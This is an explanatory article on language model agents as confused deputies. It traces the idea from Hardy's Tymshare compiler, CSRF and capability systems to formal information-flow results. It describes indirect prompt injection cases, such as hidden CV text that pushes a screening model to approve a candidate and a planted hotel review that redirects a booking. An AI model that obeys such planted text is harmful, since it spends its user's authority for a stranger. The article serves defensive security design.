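# Language Model Agents as Confused Deputies: How Ordinary Features Lend Authority to Attackers

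## Agents, authority and untrusted text

A confused deputy is a program that ends up using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy introduced the term in operating-system security in 1988 to describe a misbehaving compiler, and security researchers now apply it to language model agents. A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. An agent is a language model together with software that runs it in a loop and carries out the actions specified in its output, such as searching a mailbox or booking a room. An agent typically has access to its user's accounts, and during a task it reads e-mails, web pages and documents that strangers wrote. Attackers exploit this combination by writing text that changes what an agent does with its access when the agent reads it.

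### The agent loop

A harmless request from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, shows how the parts fit together. A user travelling to Paris asks the agent to check the reviews of a hotel that a friend recommended and, if the rating is above 4, to reserve a room from 11 to 15 January. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) run this task through a guarded design that hides the reviews from the main model. A plain agent would handle it roughly as follows.

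The developer writes a *system message* beforehand, telling the model in ordinary English that it is an assistant with tools and should not make up values it could look up. The software sends this message to the model along with a description of each tool and the user's request (the *user message*). The model returns text, in this case a *tool call*, which names a function that fetches hotel reviews and gives the hotel's name as its argument. Tool calls have a fixed format so that the software can tell them from ordinary prose. The software runs the function, adds the ratings and reviews to the conversation as a *tool result*, and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The input now includes a rating above 4, so the model produces a second tool call to make the reservation. The software makes the reservation and adds the confirmation to the conversation. On the third pass, the model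 returns an *answer* telling the user about the booking, and the loop stops because there is no tool call.

The model itself never booked anything. Costa and colleagues make the division exact by describing the model and the tools as two kinds of function, which in simplified form look like this:

model: (messages, tool descriptions) → a tool call or an answer

tool: (data store, arguments) → (changed data store, result)

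The data store stands for everything outside the conversation, such as the hotel's booking records. It appears only in the line for tools, so a model can affect the world only if the surrounding software runs a tool the model has requested, and the software does not have to run it.

Commercial products work the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose tools include a command line on the user's machine. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt contains the previous one unchanged, with the latest items at the end. This matters for security because a file that the agent read in its second step is still part of the model's input in its fiftieth, unless the conversation has grown so long that the software has replaced it with a condensed version.

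### One stream of tokens

The developer sees a conversation as separate messages, each with a role: system, user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. Before the model receives them, software joins the messages into one string and splits it into *tokens*, short pieces of text that each correspond to a number in the model's vocabulary. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the hotel reviews all reach the model in that one sequence. The model uses the sequence to compute a likely next token, then another, until the output is complete.

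Developers do intend the roles to matter. Bolin ranks system messages above user messages, and researchers have trained models to respect such rankings. Training makes a model more likely to follow the order, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that it will. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that a model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'".

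Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. A website that looks up customers by name may build its database command by pasting the name into a line of SQL, a language for querying databases. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then run commands on the database, an attack known as SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never interprets the name as a command. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, hoped that language models might one day accept instructions and data through separate channels too. In an update seven months later, Willison judged this extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models' current architecture. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies,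 conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. The record of broken defences so far gives this conjecture some support.

A clean separation would also have a drawback, because people often want an agent to follow instructions it finds while working. Costa and colleagues mention a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The to-do list reaches the model as a tool result, so its role makes it data, but the user wants the agent to follow the instructions in it.

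### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Willison proposed the name *prompt injection* on 12 September 2022, the day after Riley Goodside published examples that worked against OpenAI's GPT-3. The programs at risk simply combined a developer's fixed instruction, such as to translate a text into French, with whatever the user typed. If the user typed a new instruction, the model might follow it instead of the developer's. In this *direct* form, the attacker is the person using the program. The damage was mostly embarrassment. A user could extract the developer's instructions or, in the case of a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, get the program to post inappropriate replies under the company's name.

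In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into something the program will read while working for somebody else. David C gives the example of recruitment software that instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements for a job, then adds each candidate's CV. One candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate has no account on the recruiter's system, but the recruiter's own software delivers the text to the model.

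*Not what you've signed up for* (2023), by Kai Greshake and colleagues, treated this as a new kind of attack and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and on test applications the researchers had built. They traced it to a change in how developers used language models. The models had been stand-alone units with controlled inputs and outputs, but applications now gave them text from arbitrary sources and let them call other services.

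How much harm an attacker can do depends on those services. The CV system can only produce a wrong score, which is bad for the other candidates. For models that can call tools, David C advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

Costa and colleagues assume that the user, the developer's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that the attacker can only tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and observe the effects of some tool calls. Even this limited attacker may be able to extract confidential data or misuse the agent's tools. The researchers also note that models make mistakes without any attacker, for example by misreading what the user wanted, and that the consequences can be similar.

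### Terms from computer security

Explaining what went wrong in such a case requires terms for who may do what, and most of these terms date from the 1970s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a *principal* as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and so the unit of accountability. When Alice logs in to an office computer and opens the payroll file in a spreadsheet program, Alice is the principal because the program acts on her behalf. An organisation or another program can also be a principal.

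A *permission* is one kind of allowed access. For example, Alice may have permission to read the payroll file but not to change it. An *access list* belongs to an object and names the principals who may use it, so the payroll file might list Alice for reading and the payroll clerk for reading and writing. When a program tries to open the file, a typical system checks which account the program is running under. If the account is Alice's, the program may read the file, whether or not Alice knows.

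*Authority* is broader than permission. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses "permission" for what a program may do to the objects it can reach directly, and "authority" for all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs. Its example is Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive the player's input and perhaps save a game to a file. But ordinary operating systems run it with all of the player's authority, so it could search the player's e-mail and sell what it found without breaking any of the system's rules.

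Someone can also have authority without permission. In *Permity*, Nicol (2026) proposed to a mailing list that one new word should cover both permission and authority. Alan Karp replied on the list with the example of a web server. Only the server and its administrator have permission to read the file that holds a home page. A visitor to the site lacks that permission but has the authority to see the file's contents, because the server reads the file and sends them out. Anyone who looked only at the permissions would wrongly conclude that the file was safe for storing secrets.

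Permissions have little effect unless some component enforces them. In a report for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) described a *reference monitor*, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against the permissions of the program's user. On an ordinary computer, the part of the operating system that checks each attempt to open a file does this. Anderson's panel required the monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

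The panel then assessed a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system, against this standard. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but for input and output the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that hardware check suspended. The panel observed that the operating system was in effect an extension of the user while it worked for that user's program. Nor could the operating system serve as the monitor, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to check.

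A system's *trusted computing base* (TCB) consists of all the parts that must work correctly for its security to hold. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. On a laptop, the TCB includes the core of the operating system but should not include a game such as Solitaire.

Whether the language model is part of an agent's trusted computing base depends on how the developer builds the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for keeping the model out by having the surrounding system check each of its requests against a policy that outside content cannot loosen, as an operating system does with calls from a possibly hostile program. Many developers may wrongly believe they have done this. If only the model's training stops an agent from obeying a hidden instruction, the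 model is in the trusted computing base whatever the developer intended, and nobody can yet analyse a large model as completely as Anderson's panel required.

### Whose authority?

In the Paris example, the agent reserves the room through the user's account. The booking service checks that the account may make reservations and confirms the room. Suppose one of the reviews had contained a sentence aimed at agents, and after reading it the model had requested a room at a different hotel. The software would have run a tool call in the same format under the same login, and the booking service's check would still have succeeded. The reviewer has no permission to use the account, but would have gained some authority over it in Miller and Shapiro's sense, much as Karp's visitor has authority to see the contents of a file that only the server may read.

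This resemblance is why David C describes the model as an "inherently confusable" deputy. The access list worked as designed, since it records which account may book rooms, not who wanted this particular one. David C also cites a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. This rule would make the planted sentence harmless, but it would also prevent the legitimate booking, because the agent has to read the reviews before it knows whether to book, and the reviewers have no right to spend the user's money. Designs that label data by its origin are meant to be less restrictive. They must specify whether an agent acting on what it has read uses the authority of the user who set the task or of whoever wrote the text.

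## The confused deputy

The original confused deputy was a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy describes the story as nearly true, with inessential details changed, and dates the events to about eleven years before the paper, around 1977.

### The lost billing file

Tymshare kept the compiler, FORT, in a directory called SYSX. Customers ran it on their own programs and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Hardy and colleagues wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they changed the compiler to record this in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. They wrote STAT's name into the compiler.

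A program normally ran with the rights of the person who started it, and ordinary customers could not write in SYSX. To let the compiler update STAT, Tymshare gave it a *home files license*, a mark on the compiler's file that allowed it to write to any file in the same directory.

SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing records. One customer learned this name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

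Every part had worked as designed. The customer typed a file name where one belonged, the compiler sent its output to the named file, and the operating system applied its rule correctly. Hardy does not say whether the customer meant any harm.

### Attempts at a repair

The compiler could check the name before using it, but the obvious rules all have problems. Rejecting every name that points to another directory would block customers who had good reasons to send output there. Rejecting only names in SYSX would block anyone with legitimate access who wanted output there, and the directory did not yet have that name when programmers wrote the output code. Rejecting only BILL would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, and someone would have had to change the compiler whenever a new one was added.

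All these checks are attempts to infer from the spelling of a file's name whether the customer may write to it. The operating system could have determined this from the customer's own permissions, but it checked the compiler's licence as well.

Narrowing the licence to cover only STAT would not have been enough either because, as Hardy notes, STAT also needs protection. The billing records would have been safe, but a customer could still have named STAT as the output file and destroyed the statistics.

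Tymshare fixed the problem by adding a system call to "switch hats", which let a program choose one of its two authorities before making a request. The compiler could now ask to open the debugging file using only the customer's authority, so a request to open BILL would fail. This solved the immediate problem, but some of Tymshare's applications needed more than two authorities, and programs also had kinds of authority unrelated to files. Hardy saw no obvious way to generalise the call, and it required changes across the system.

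The rules for opening a file were already complicated, with fourteen "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote them down. Each new clause that allowed some kind of access created holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that had a legitimate need. For example, the compiler's code for writing output files was correct when written but became wrong when Tymshare granted the licence, although nobody had changed that code. To notice the problem in advance, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

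Hardy concludes that the compiler uses Tymshare's authority to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output, but "had no way of expressing these intents" to the operating system. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and permit its use.

### A definition

Hardy gives no formal definition. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, Miller (2026) posted a chatbot's explanation of the problem to a mailing list on capability security. Alan Karp then offered a short definition: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." *Designating* a resource means saying which one an action concerns, as the customer did by typing BILL. Taken literally, the definition is too broad, since it would also cover the public web server in Karp's earlier example, which is working as intended.

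MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the weakness as a product passing on a request without sufficiently preserving where it came from, so that the product appears to be the source. CVE Find's *CWE-441 Detail* (2006), a fuller copy of the entry, gives three conditions that must all hold for such forwarding to be a vulnerability. The intermediary must have different access from the attacker, the attacker must be unable to reach the target directly, and the attacker must be able to create a request that the intermediary is not explicitly meant to forward on the attacker's behalf.

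Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, give what they believe is the first formal definition. They model a program with a gap in it, where an attacker may insert any code, which then runs with only the attacker's rights. Take any object *r* that the attacker would like to change. The program is free of confused deputy attacks on *r* if at least one of these statements is true:

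- *No control:* *r* ends up with the same value whatever code the attacker inserts.
- *No need for a deputy:* the attacker's code, running alone with the attacker's rights, could have given *r* its final value.

Both are false for BILL. The file's contents depend on the source program, and a customer could not have written them there directly.

The test needs one exception. Customers of a pay-per-use compiler legitimately influence its billing records, because a longer source program may lead to a larger bill. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer mark a piece of code as *endorsed*, which exempts it from the test. Whether something counts as an attack then depends partly on what influence the deputy's author meant to allow.

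On a definition that combines these accounts, a program is a confused deputy when another party decides what it does to an object, that party could not have done this with its own permissions, and the program succeeds by using a permission it holds for a different purpose. Tymshare's compiler fits this definition because it had its licence so that it could update STAT, but the public web server does not, because it has permission to read its pages so that it can show them to visitors.

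This definition describes an outcome, but Hardy's case also had a particular cause. The customer supplied only a name, and the operating system added the permission automatically. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an article on web security, calls such authority *ambient*, meaning that the program making a request never specifies which authority to use, and its surroundings add everything that might be relevant. Miller (2009) states that to avoid this, a system must let each request use only permissions that the requester both has and has chosen for that request. The compiler did have permission to write to the file, but the system applied it to a request for which the compiler, given the choice, would not have used it.

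### Forged requests and hijacked clicks

In *cross-site request forgery* (CSRF), the deputy is a web browser. When a user logs in to a webmail site, the site typically gives the browser a *cookie*, a small piece of data that the browser sends with every later request to that site. The site treats requests carrying the cookie as the user's own. If the user then visits a hostile page, the page can make the browser send the mail site a request to delete all the user's messages. The browser adds the cookie, and the site deletes the messages.

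This matches every part of the definition. The owner of the hostile page chose the action, could not have performed it without the user's login, and succeeded through a cookie meant for the user's own requests. The cause is also the one Hardy identified, since the browser works for both the user and the pages it displays, and the request does not show which of them initiated it. The most popular countermeasure, according to Waterken, is for the site to put an unguessable secret in its genuine forms and refuse requests that lack it. A hostile page can still specify the action, but the site will refuse the request because the page cannot supply the secret.

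*Clickjacking* is a less clear example. The attacker loads an invisible page from another site over something harmless, such as a game. When the user clicks on the game, the click lands on a hidden button that, for example, starts a webcam recording. The Waterken article attributes this attack to ambient authority too, because the attacker names the page and the browser fetches it with the user's cookies. It argues that transparency is not the root of the problem, since the attacker can instead switch the browser to the sensitive page just as the user is about to click. An unguessable address for that page would stop both versions.

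*Clickjacking*, by Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, gives a different root cause: the attacker shows the user a sensitive control out of context. Each diagnosis fits a different step of the attack. The browser is a confused deputy in the full sense when it loads the page. When the user presses the button, they have every right to do so but don't know what it does. The definition of a confused deputy doesn't fit this step because it covers programs, and here the user is deceived.

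### Trojan horses, injected code and excess permissions

Hardy calls the Trojan horse the "companion problem". A customer who runs the compiler lends it their rights, which a malicious compiler could use to read or destroy their files. The attacker in that case is the program's author, whereas at Tymshare the program was not malicious and the person running it caused the damage.

Code injection is harder to separate from the confused deputy problem. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, but a similar fix would not have saved the billing file, because Tymshare's operating system already received the file name separately and never treated BILL as a command. SQL injection can still meet the definition above, because the visitor gets the website to use its database permissions for something the visitor could not do alone. Rajani and colleagues treat it as a confused deputy attack in which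 the attacker controls the value that a trusted web server writes but not where the server writes it.

The notes that CVE Find reproduces suggest that most vulnerabilities requiring an active attacker could be seen as confused deputy problems. Even in a buffer overflow, where input overruns the memory reserved for it, the program was already authorized to run code. But a label this broad doesn't help much in choosing a fix. It is more useful to ask whether the program misread data as instructions, the system attached a permission that nobody had chosen, or both.

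Excess permission is a separate fault. The Solitaire program in the previous section has far more authority than it needs, but if it takes no requests from outsiders, nobody can use it as a deputy. A compiler with permission to write only STAT has no excess permission, yet it can still become a confused deputy. Karp says that the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions it needs, has nothing to do with confused deputies. He is right about the cause, but the claim is too strong as practical advice, since a narrower licence would have protected the billing records.

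### Access lists with more than two parties

Hardy left showing that access lists do not solve the problem as an exercise for the reader. Tyler Close took this up in *ACLs don't* (ACL stands for access control list). The paper argues that access lists cannot produce correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two principals, because the information needed is lost as messages pass from one party to the next.

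Close (2009) gave a worked example to a group that was drafting web standards. The group was discussing CORS, a set of rules for letting a page from one site send requests to another, with the browser stating which site the page came from. In the example, a photo site and a printing site both keep their files with the same storage site. To print a picture, the following happens:

1. The photo site asks the printing site for a new print job.
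2. The printing site creates an empty file at the storage site, gives the photo site permission to write to it, and replies with the file's address.
3. The photo site asks the storage site to copy the picture to that address. The storage site sees that the request comes from the photo site, which may write there, and makes the copy.

Suppose the printing site replies with the address of another of the user's photos. The photo site sends the same kind of request, and the storage site accepts it because the photo site has permission to write. The copy then overwrites a photo that the printing site had no permission to change. The access list can prevent this only by denying the photo site the right to change its own files.

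Ian Hickson, another participant, objected that the photo site was simply trusting potentially hostile input. Close asked what it should have checked. It could refuse any address belonging to one of its own files, but that would require a list like Hardy's list of sensitive files, and every site that accepts addresses from others would need one. It could also ask the storage site whether the printing site may write to the address. Karp objects to such checks because letting a deputy learn a requester's permissions can break an organisation's policy or even the law, and cites HIPAA, the US law on health information.

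The catalogue entry at CVE Find recommends passing the identity of whoever initiated a transaction all the way to the target. This would not help in Close's example, because the photo site did initiate the copy and the printing site only supplied an address. At Tymshare it would have protected BILL but also stopped the compiler from recording statistics, since the customer who started the compiler had no right to write to STAT. As Karp points out, the code that updates the log acts for the compiler, not for the requester.

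Close's argument is therefore convincing against systems that decide only by who sent a request. It is weaker against access lists that also let the sender specify whose authority it is using. The photo site could then specify that it was writing to the address on the printing site's authority, much as Tymshare's compiler could after the repair, and the storage site could check the printing site's permissions and refuse. Hardy's experience suggests that this becomes unwieldy as authorities multiply, but that practical objection doesn't prove that the approach must fail.

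The paper's web page lists a rejection from a 2009 conference alongside its publication as an HP Labs report. Replies in the standards group mostly questioned what followed from the argument. Miller challenged opponents to cite published answers to the case for capabilities. Stachowiak (2009) answered that the literature Miller had cited did not settle how to design secure systems, and that the group's job was to find concrete flaws in concrete protocols. Close tried to show one with the printing example from that June.

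That December, Close argued for an alternative called UM, which would leave out the automatic identification. Close said it would eliminate an entire class of attacks, much as moving from C to a memory-safe language eliminates buffer overflows. Sicking (2009) agreed that UM would make these attacks less likely but doubted that it would eliminate them. Sicking thought developers would probably send all their requests through a library that added the site's security token to each one. If the site then used this library with an address from a third party, the token would be sent there too, and the site could be confused just as before.

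## Capabilities and the confusions they cannot prevent

The *capabilities* that Hardy wanted in place of file names can stand for any resource, and each one both designates the resource and authorizes some kind of access to it. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), an introductory essay, explains the idea with a word processor. When a user picks a document from a menu, a typical operating system gives the word processor a file name, which the program passes back to open the file. The program could pass back the name of any other file the user has permission to open, and the system would open it. If the system instead opened the chosen document itself and gave the program only a handle to it, the user would see the same menu, but the program could reach only that document.

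A handle to a resource is a capability if programs cannot forge it. A file name isn't a capability, because anyone can type one. A program can get a capability only by creating the resource, receiving the capability from another program that has it, or starting with it. Each capability also specifies the kind of access, so a capability to read a file is different from one to write it.

In Hardy's version of the compiler, the operators give it a capability for the statistics file, and a customer who wants debugging output supplies a capability for the file that should receive it. The compiler uses the operators' capability to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging output. A customer who wanted to overwrite the billing records or the statistics file would need a capability to write to that file, and knowing its name would not be enough. Because each capability includes the permission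 to use its file, the compiler does not have to inspect names or switch between the operators' authority and the customer's.

Hardy had feared that capabilities would fill most of a system's storage, but reported that in practice capability systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced many other mechanisms. The paper gives no measurements, and Hardy worked for Key Logic, which had built KeyKOS, a capability system.

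### Designation and ambient authority

Textbooks often present access lists and capabilities as two ways of storing one table, with a row for each user and a column for each file. An access list is a column, and a list of capabilities is a row. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that this comparison leaves out how programs refer to files. An access list points from a file to its users, so the users need a separate way to name the file. A capability points from a program to the file, so it can serve as both the name and the permission.

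They describe seven properties that distinguish such systems. Two matter most for confused deputies:

- *No designation without authority:* designating a resource always conveys the authority to use it.
- *No ambient authority:* a program must select the authority it uses for each access.

Ambient authority has been compared to a door that opens by itself for anyone with a right to enter. The usual Unix call for opening a file works this way, because a program supplies a file name but no credentials, and the call succeeds or fails.

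If programs in a system can designate only what they have authority to use, the system also has no ambient authority. Every request must designate something, and if the designator carries the permission, making the request selects that permission. The reverse does not hold. With ordinary keys, a person has to choose a key to open a door but can point at a door without having its key. A compiler with separate keys for the billing file and the customer's file would be safe if it used each key only for its proper purpose. But if it tried every key until one worked, a customer could still name the billing file and have the compiler overwrite it.

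Miller and colleagues rate systems with ambient authority as hopeless against confused deputies, systems with separate keys as better, and systems that combine designation with authority as best. They add that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs, a caveat that later discussions often omit. A deputy still has to keep track of what each of its permissions is for.

### File descriptors and Capsicum

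Unix has something close to a capability. When a program opens a file, the operating system returns a *file descriptor*, a small number that the program uses to read and write the file later. A program can't gain access by guessing a number, because the system keeps its own record of which files each running program has open. A program can inherit descriptors from the program that started it, or receive them from another program through a communication channel. Lecture slides from the University of Texas describe how to fix the compiler this way. A small launcher with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher has only the customer's rights, its attempt to open the billing file fails before the compiler is involved.

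Ordinary descriptors have two weaknesses as capabilities. They grant broad rights, so even a read-only descriptor lets a program change a file's permission settings. A program can also ignore its descriptors and open another file by name. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) addressed both problems with an extension to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system.

Capsicum adds a *capability mode*, in which a program cannot access anything through a shared set of names, such as file paths or process numbers. The program cannot leave this mode, and any program it starts is in the mode too. Capsicum also wraps descriptors in capabilities, each of which carries some of about 60 possible rights. A program can make a new capability from an old one only with the same rights or fewer, a restriction known as *attenuation*. A capability can also stand for a directory, so a program can be allowed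 to open the libraries in one directory but not the password file in another.

Watson and colleagues adapted several existing programs. They added two lines to tcpdump, which displays network traffic and has a history of vulnerabilities, so that it enters capability mode after opening what it needs. This broke its lookups of internet names, because a library opened its configuration file only at the first lookup, when tcpdump was already in capability mode. They fixed this by sending lookups to a separate local service. The compression tool gzip needed 409 more lines, about 16% of its source code. Its main process now opens the files and passes one capability for input and one for output to an isolated process, which compresses or decompresses the data.

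If a malicious archive takes over the isolated process, the attacker cannot reach the user's other files. But the attacker can still decide what goes into the output file, because the process has to write there. Capsicum limits where code can write but not what it writes, so a deputy can still do harm through a file it is allowed to change.

### Two ways of enforcing one policy

Rajani and colleagues examined this gap with a small programming language. Its memory consists of *references*, cells that each hold a value and belong to a principal. For each reference *r*, the language has a read capability and a write capability. A program is a series of *regions*, and each region runs its commands with the rights of one principal. Principals are ranked, and a region running for principal *A* may write to *r* only if

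A ≥ O(r)

where O(r) is the owner of *r*. The language has two sets of execution rules for enforcing this policy.

Under the *access control* rules, a region may hold or pass on a write capability that it has no right to use, and the program stops only if the region tries to write with it.

Under the *capability* rules, the check happens earlier. Whenever a region computes or reads a value that is a write capability, the program stops unless the region has the right to use it. A region therefore never holds a write capability it is not allowed to use, which is how Rajani and colleagues express the principle of "no designation without authority". They compare this to Firefox, which intercepts objects passing between websites and restricts them according to a policy.

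Both sets of rules prevent a region from writing directly to a reference it has no right to change. They are not equivalent, however. Rajani and colleagues prove that every step the capability rules allow is also allowed by the access control rules. In symbols, with H for the memory and P for the program still to run:

(H, P) →capability (H′, P′) implies (H, P) →access control (H′, P′)

The reverse is false. Suppose a region may write to one cell but not to another, and it tries to store a write capability for the forbidden cell in the permitted one. Access control allows this because the region writes only where it may. The capability rules stop the program as soon as the region computes the forbidden capability. Access control is therefore strictly more permissive, and the extra behavior it allows is what the Tymshare customer did, which was to pass on a reference to something the customer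 could not write.

### Explicit and implicit designation

Rajani and colleagues then applied their test for confused deputy attacks to both sets of rules. A program passes if, for each reference the attacker would like to change, the attacker either has no control over its final value or could have written that value without the deputy.

In Rajani and colleagues' simplified compiler, the customer stores a reference to the output file in a cell, and the compiler later writes its output to that file. Under access control, the customer can store a reference to a protected file, and the attack succeeds. Under the capability rules, the customer's region stops when it computes that reference. They call this kind of attack *explicit designation*, because the deputy gets the capability for the target from the attacker, and they show that the capability rules prevent it.

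In *implicit designation*, the deputy already has the capability, and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it. A simple example has two cells, a shared one that the attacker can write to and a protected one that only the deputy can write to. The deputy copies the shared cell into the protected one, so whatever number the attacker writes in the shared cell ends up in the protected cell. The attacker controls the result and could not have written it directly, so both conditions of the definition fail. The capability rules don't prevent this, because the number is not a capability and the deputy uses its own capability exactly as programmed.

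They give two more cases. In one, the deputy writes either 41 or 42 to a protected cell, depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker sets. In the other, a capability for the protected cell is already in memory when the program starts. The attacker is not allowed to use it, but the deputy reads it and writes a number that the attacker supplied.

It is debatable whether the copying program is confused. Under Karp's short definition it is not, because the attacker never designates the protected cell. It also lacks the fault Hardy found in the compiler, since it selects the right permission for the intended write. Rajani and colleagues read earlier work, including Miller and colleagues' *Capability Myths Demolished*, as suggesting that capabilities make confused deputy attacks impossible. That paper claims only that capabilities prevent the common type of attack, in which a malicious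 party designates a resource that it should not access. The proof is best understood as correcting an overstatement about capabilities, and it leaves Hardy's repair of the compiler intact. The owner of the protected cell suffers the same loss whether or not the program is called confused, which is a good reason to include these cases when judging a defence.

### When capabilities are enough

Code with more rights than the attacker can obtain a capability for a protected cell in three ways: its programmer wrote the capability into the code, it reads the capability from memory, or the attacker passes it along. The capability rules already prevent the attacker from passing one. Rajani and colleagues prove that these rules prevent all confused deputy attacks if a program also meets two conditions:

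- No privileged code contains a write capability for a protected cell that interests the attacker, unless the programmer has marked that code as *endorsed*.
- No cell in the initial memory contains such a capability.

The proof shows that these conditions, together with the capability rules, prevent unendorsed code from ever writing to the protected cells, so there are no such writes for an attacker to influence. But a deputy is useful because it can do things for people that they cannot do themselves, and Rajani and colleagues concede that the restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

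Endorsement again allows some useful programs, such as the pay-per-use compiler that writes its customers' bills. Hardy's repaired compiler would need the same exemption for its statistics, which depend on the programs that customers submit. The theorem gives no assurance about the endorsed code, where the compiler combines a customer's data with its own authority.

The capability rules can also stop harmless programs. Suppose a deputy always writes 1 to a protected cell, so an attacker can't influence the cell or the value. The whole program still halts if the attacker's region merely computes a reference it has no right to use.

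### Tracking where values came from

To remove the restrictions, Rajani and colleagues returned to the access control rules and added *provenance tracking*, which records who could have influenced each value. Agent designs that label data by origin use the same idea.

Every value carries a principal as its label. A constant in the program has the highest label. When a program reads a cell, the result's label drops to the *meet* of the cell owner and the label on the reference, that is, the highest principal that ranks no higher than either. An unendorsed region may then write to *r* only if

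label of the reference ⊓ label of the value ≥ O(r)

where ⊓ stands for the meet. This check comes on top of the ordinary one that the region itself may write there. In the copying example, 42 comes from a cell that the attacker can write to, so its label is too low for the protected cell and the write fails. In the compiler example, the output reference has a low label for the same reason.

This *explicit* tracking misses the program that chooses between 41 and 42. Both numbers are constants with the highest label, although the attacker determines which one the program writes. *Full* tracking therefore adds a label for the program's current position, traditionally called *pc*, for program counter. When the program enters a branch or loop, pc drops to the meet of its old value and the label of the condition. It returns to the old value when the program leaves. The condition for an unendorsed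 write becomes

label of the reference ⊓ label of the value ⊓ pc ≥ O(r)

The four attacks then come out as follows:

| What the attacker does | Access control | Capabilities | Explicit tracking | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a reference to a protected file | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Supplies a value that the deputy copies | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |
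| Chooses which branch the deputy takes | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped |
| Supplies a value for a capability already in attacker-writable memory | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |

Rajani and colleagues prove that full tracking prevents confused deputy attacks in every program in the language, except in endorsed code, whatever the program's initial memory contains. Their proof establishes a stronger property, *non-interference*, which means that nothing the attacker can write affects protected data. They state in the paper's technical appendix that full tracking also works when programs can calculate references by arithmetic.

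Full tracking is slower than explicit tracking and stops some harmless programs. For example, it halts a program that copies data from a less trusted cell to a more trusted one, even when no attacker is present.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* states that removing the possibility of confused deputies requires combining designation and authorization, as capabilities do. The copying program shows that combining them is not sufficient. It is not strictly necessary either, since full tracking builds on access control, which keeps them separate. Combining them may still be the simplest way to stop explicit designation.

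*Type-Confusion Security* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies information-flow labels to a case of explicit designation. A currency exchange on a blockchain asks each user for a payment function, which it calls to collect the user's money. An attacker supplies the exchange's own payment function, and the exchange pays out when it should be collecting. In the paper's model anyone may call any function, so a reference to one gives no special authority.

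Ren and colleagues label each function according to whether untrusted code may cause it to run. When the exchange calls a function that a user supplied, it marks the call as untrusted, and its own payment function does not run when called this way. Checking the function when the user first supplies it would not work, because the exchange would have to rely on the attacker's description of it. They proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that with their run-time checks, attackers who lie about such labels gain nothing over attackers who respect them. They consider this approach less error-prone than capabilities.

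### How far the theorems reach

The definition used by Rajani and colleagues covers only writing to cells. Any region may read a cell for which it has a read capability, so a deputy that reveals a secret to an attacker can still pass the test. The definition also covers only programs that finish, so an attacker who makes the deputy halt has not carried out an attack in this sense, even if customers can no longer use the deputy.

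The guarantee for full tracking also depends on the language being small. The language has no functions, messages or simultaneous processes, and its rules label every influence on every value. A real system would have to label every influence across databases, networks and programs by different authors. The negative result about capabilities applies to real systems more easily, because in almost any system a programmer can write a deputy that copies untrusted data into a protected place.

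Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, notes that the guarantee holds "unconditionally" only within this language, and proposes a rule for larger systems. The paper models a run as a network of events linked by cause and effect, each with a set of permitted actions. An ordinary event may have only permissions that all its direct causes have. So if ordinary events lead from a request to an effect, the effect can use only authority that the request carried. This covers all four attacks in the table, no matter how many events or how much time separates the request from the effect.

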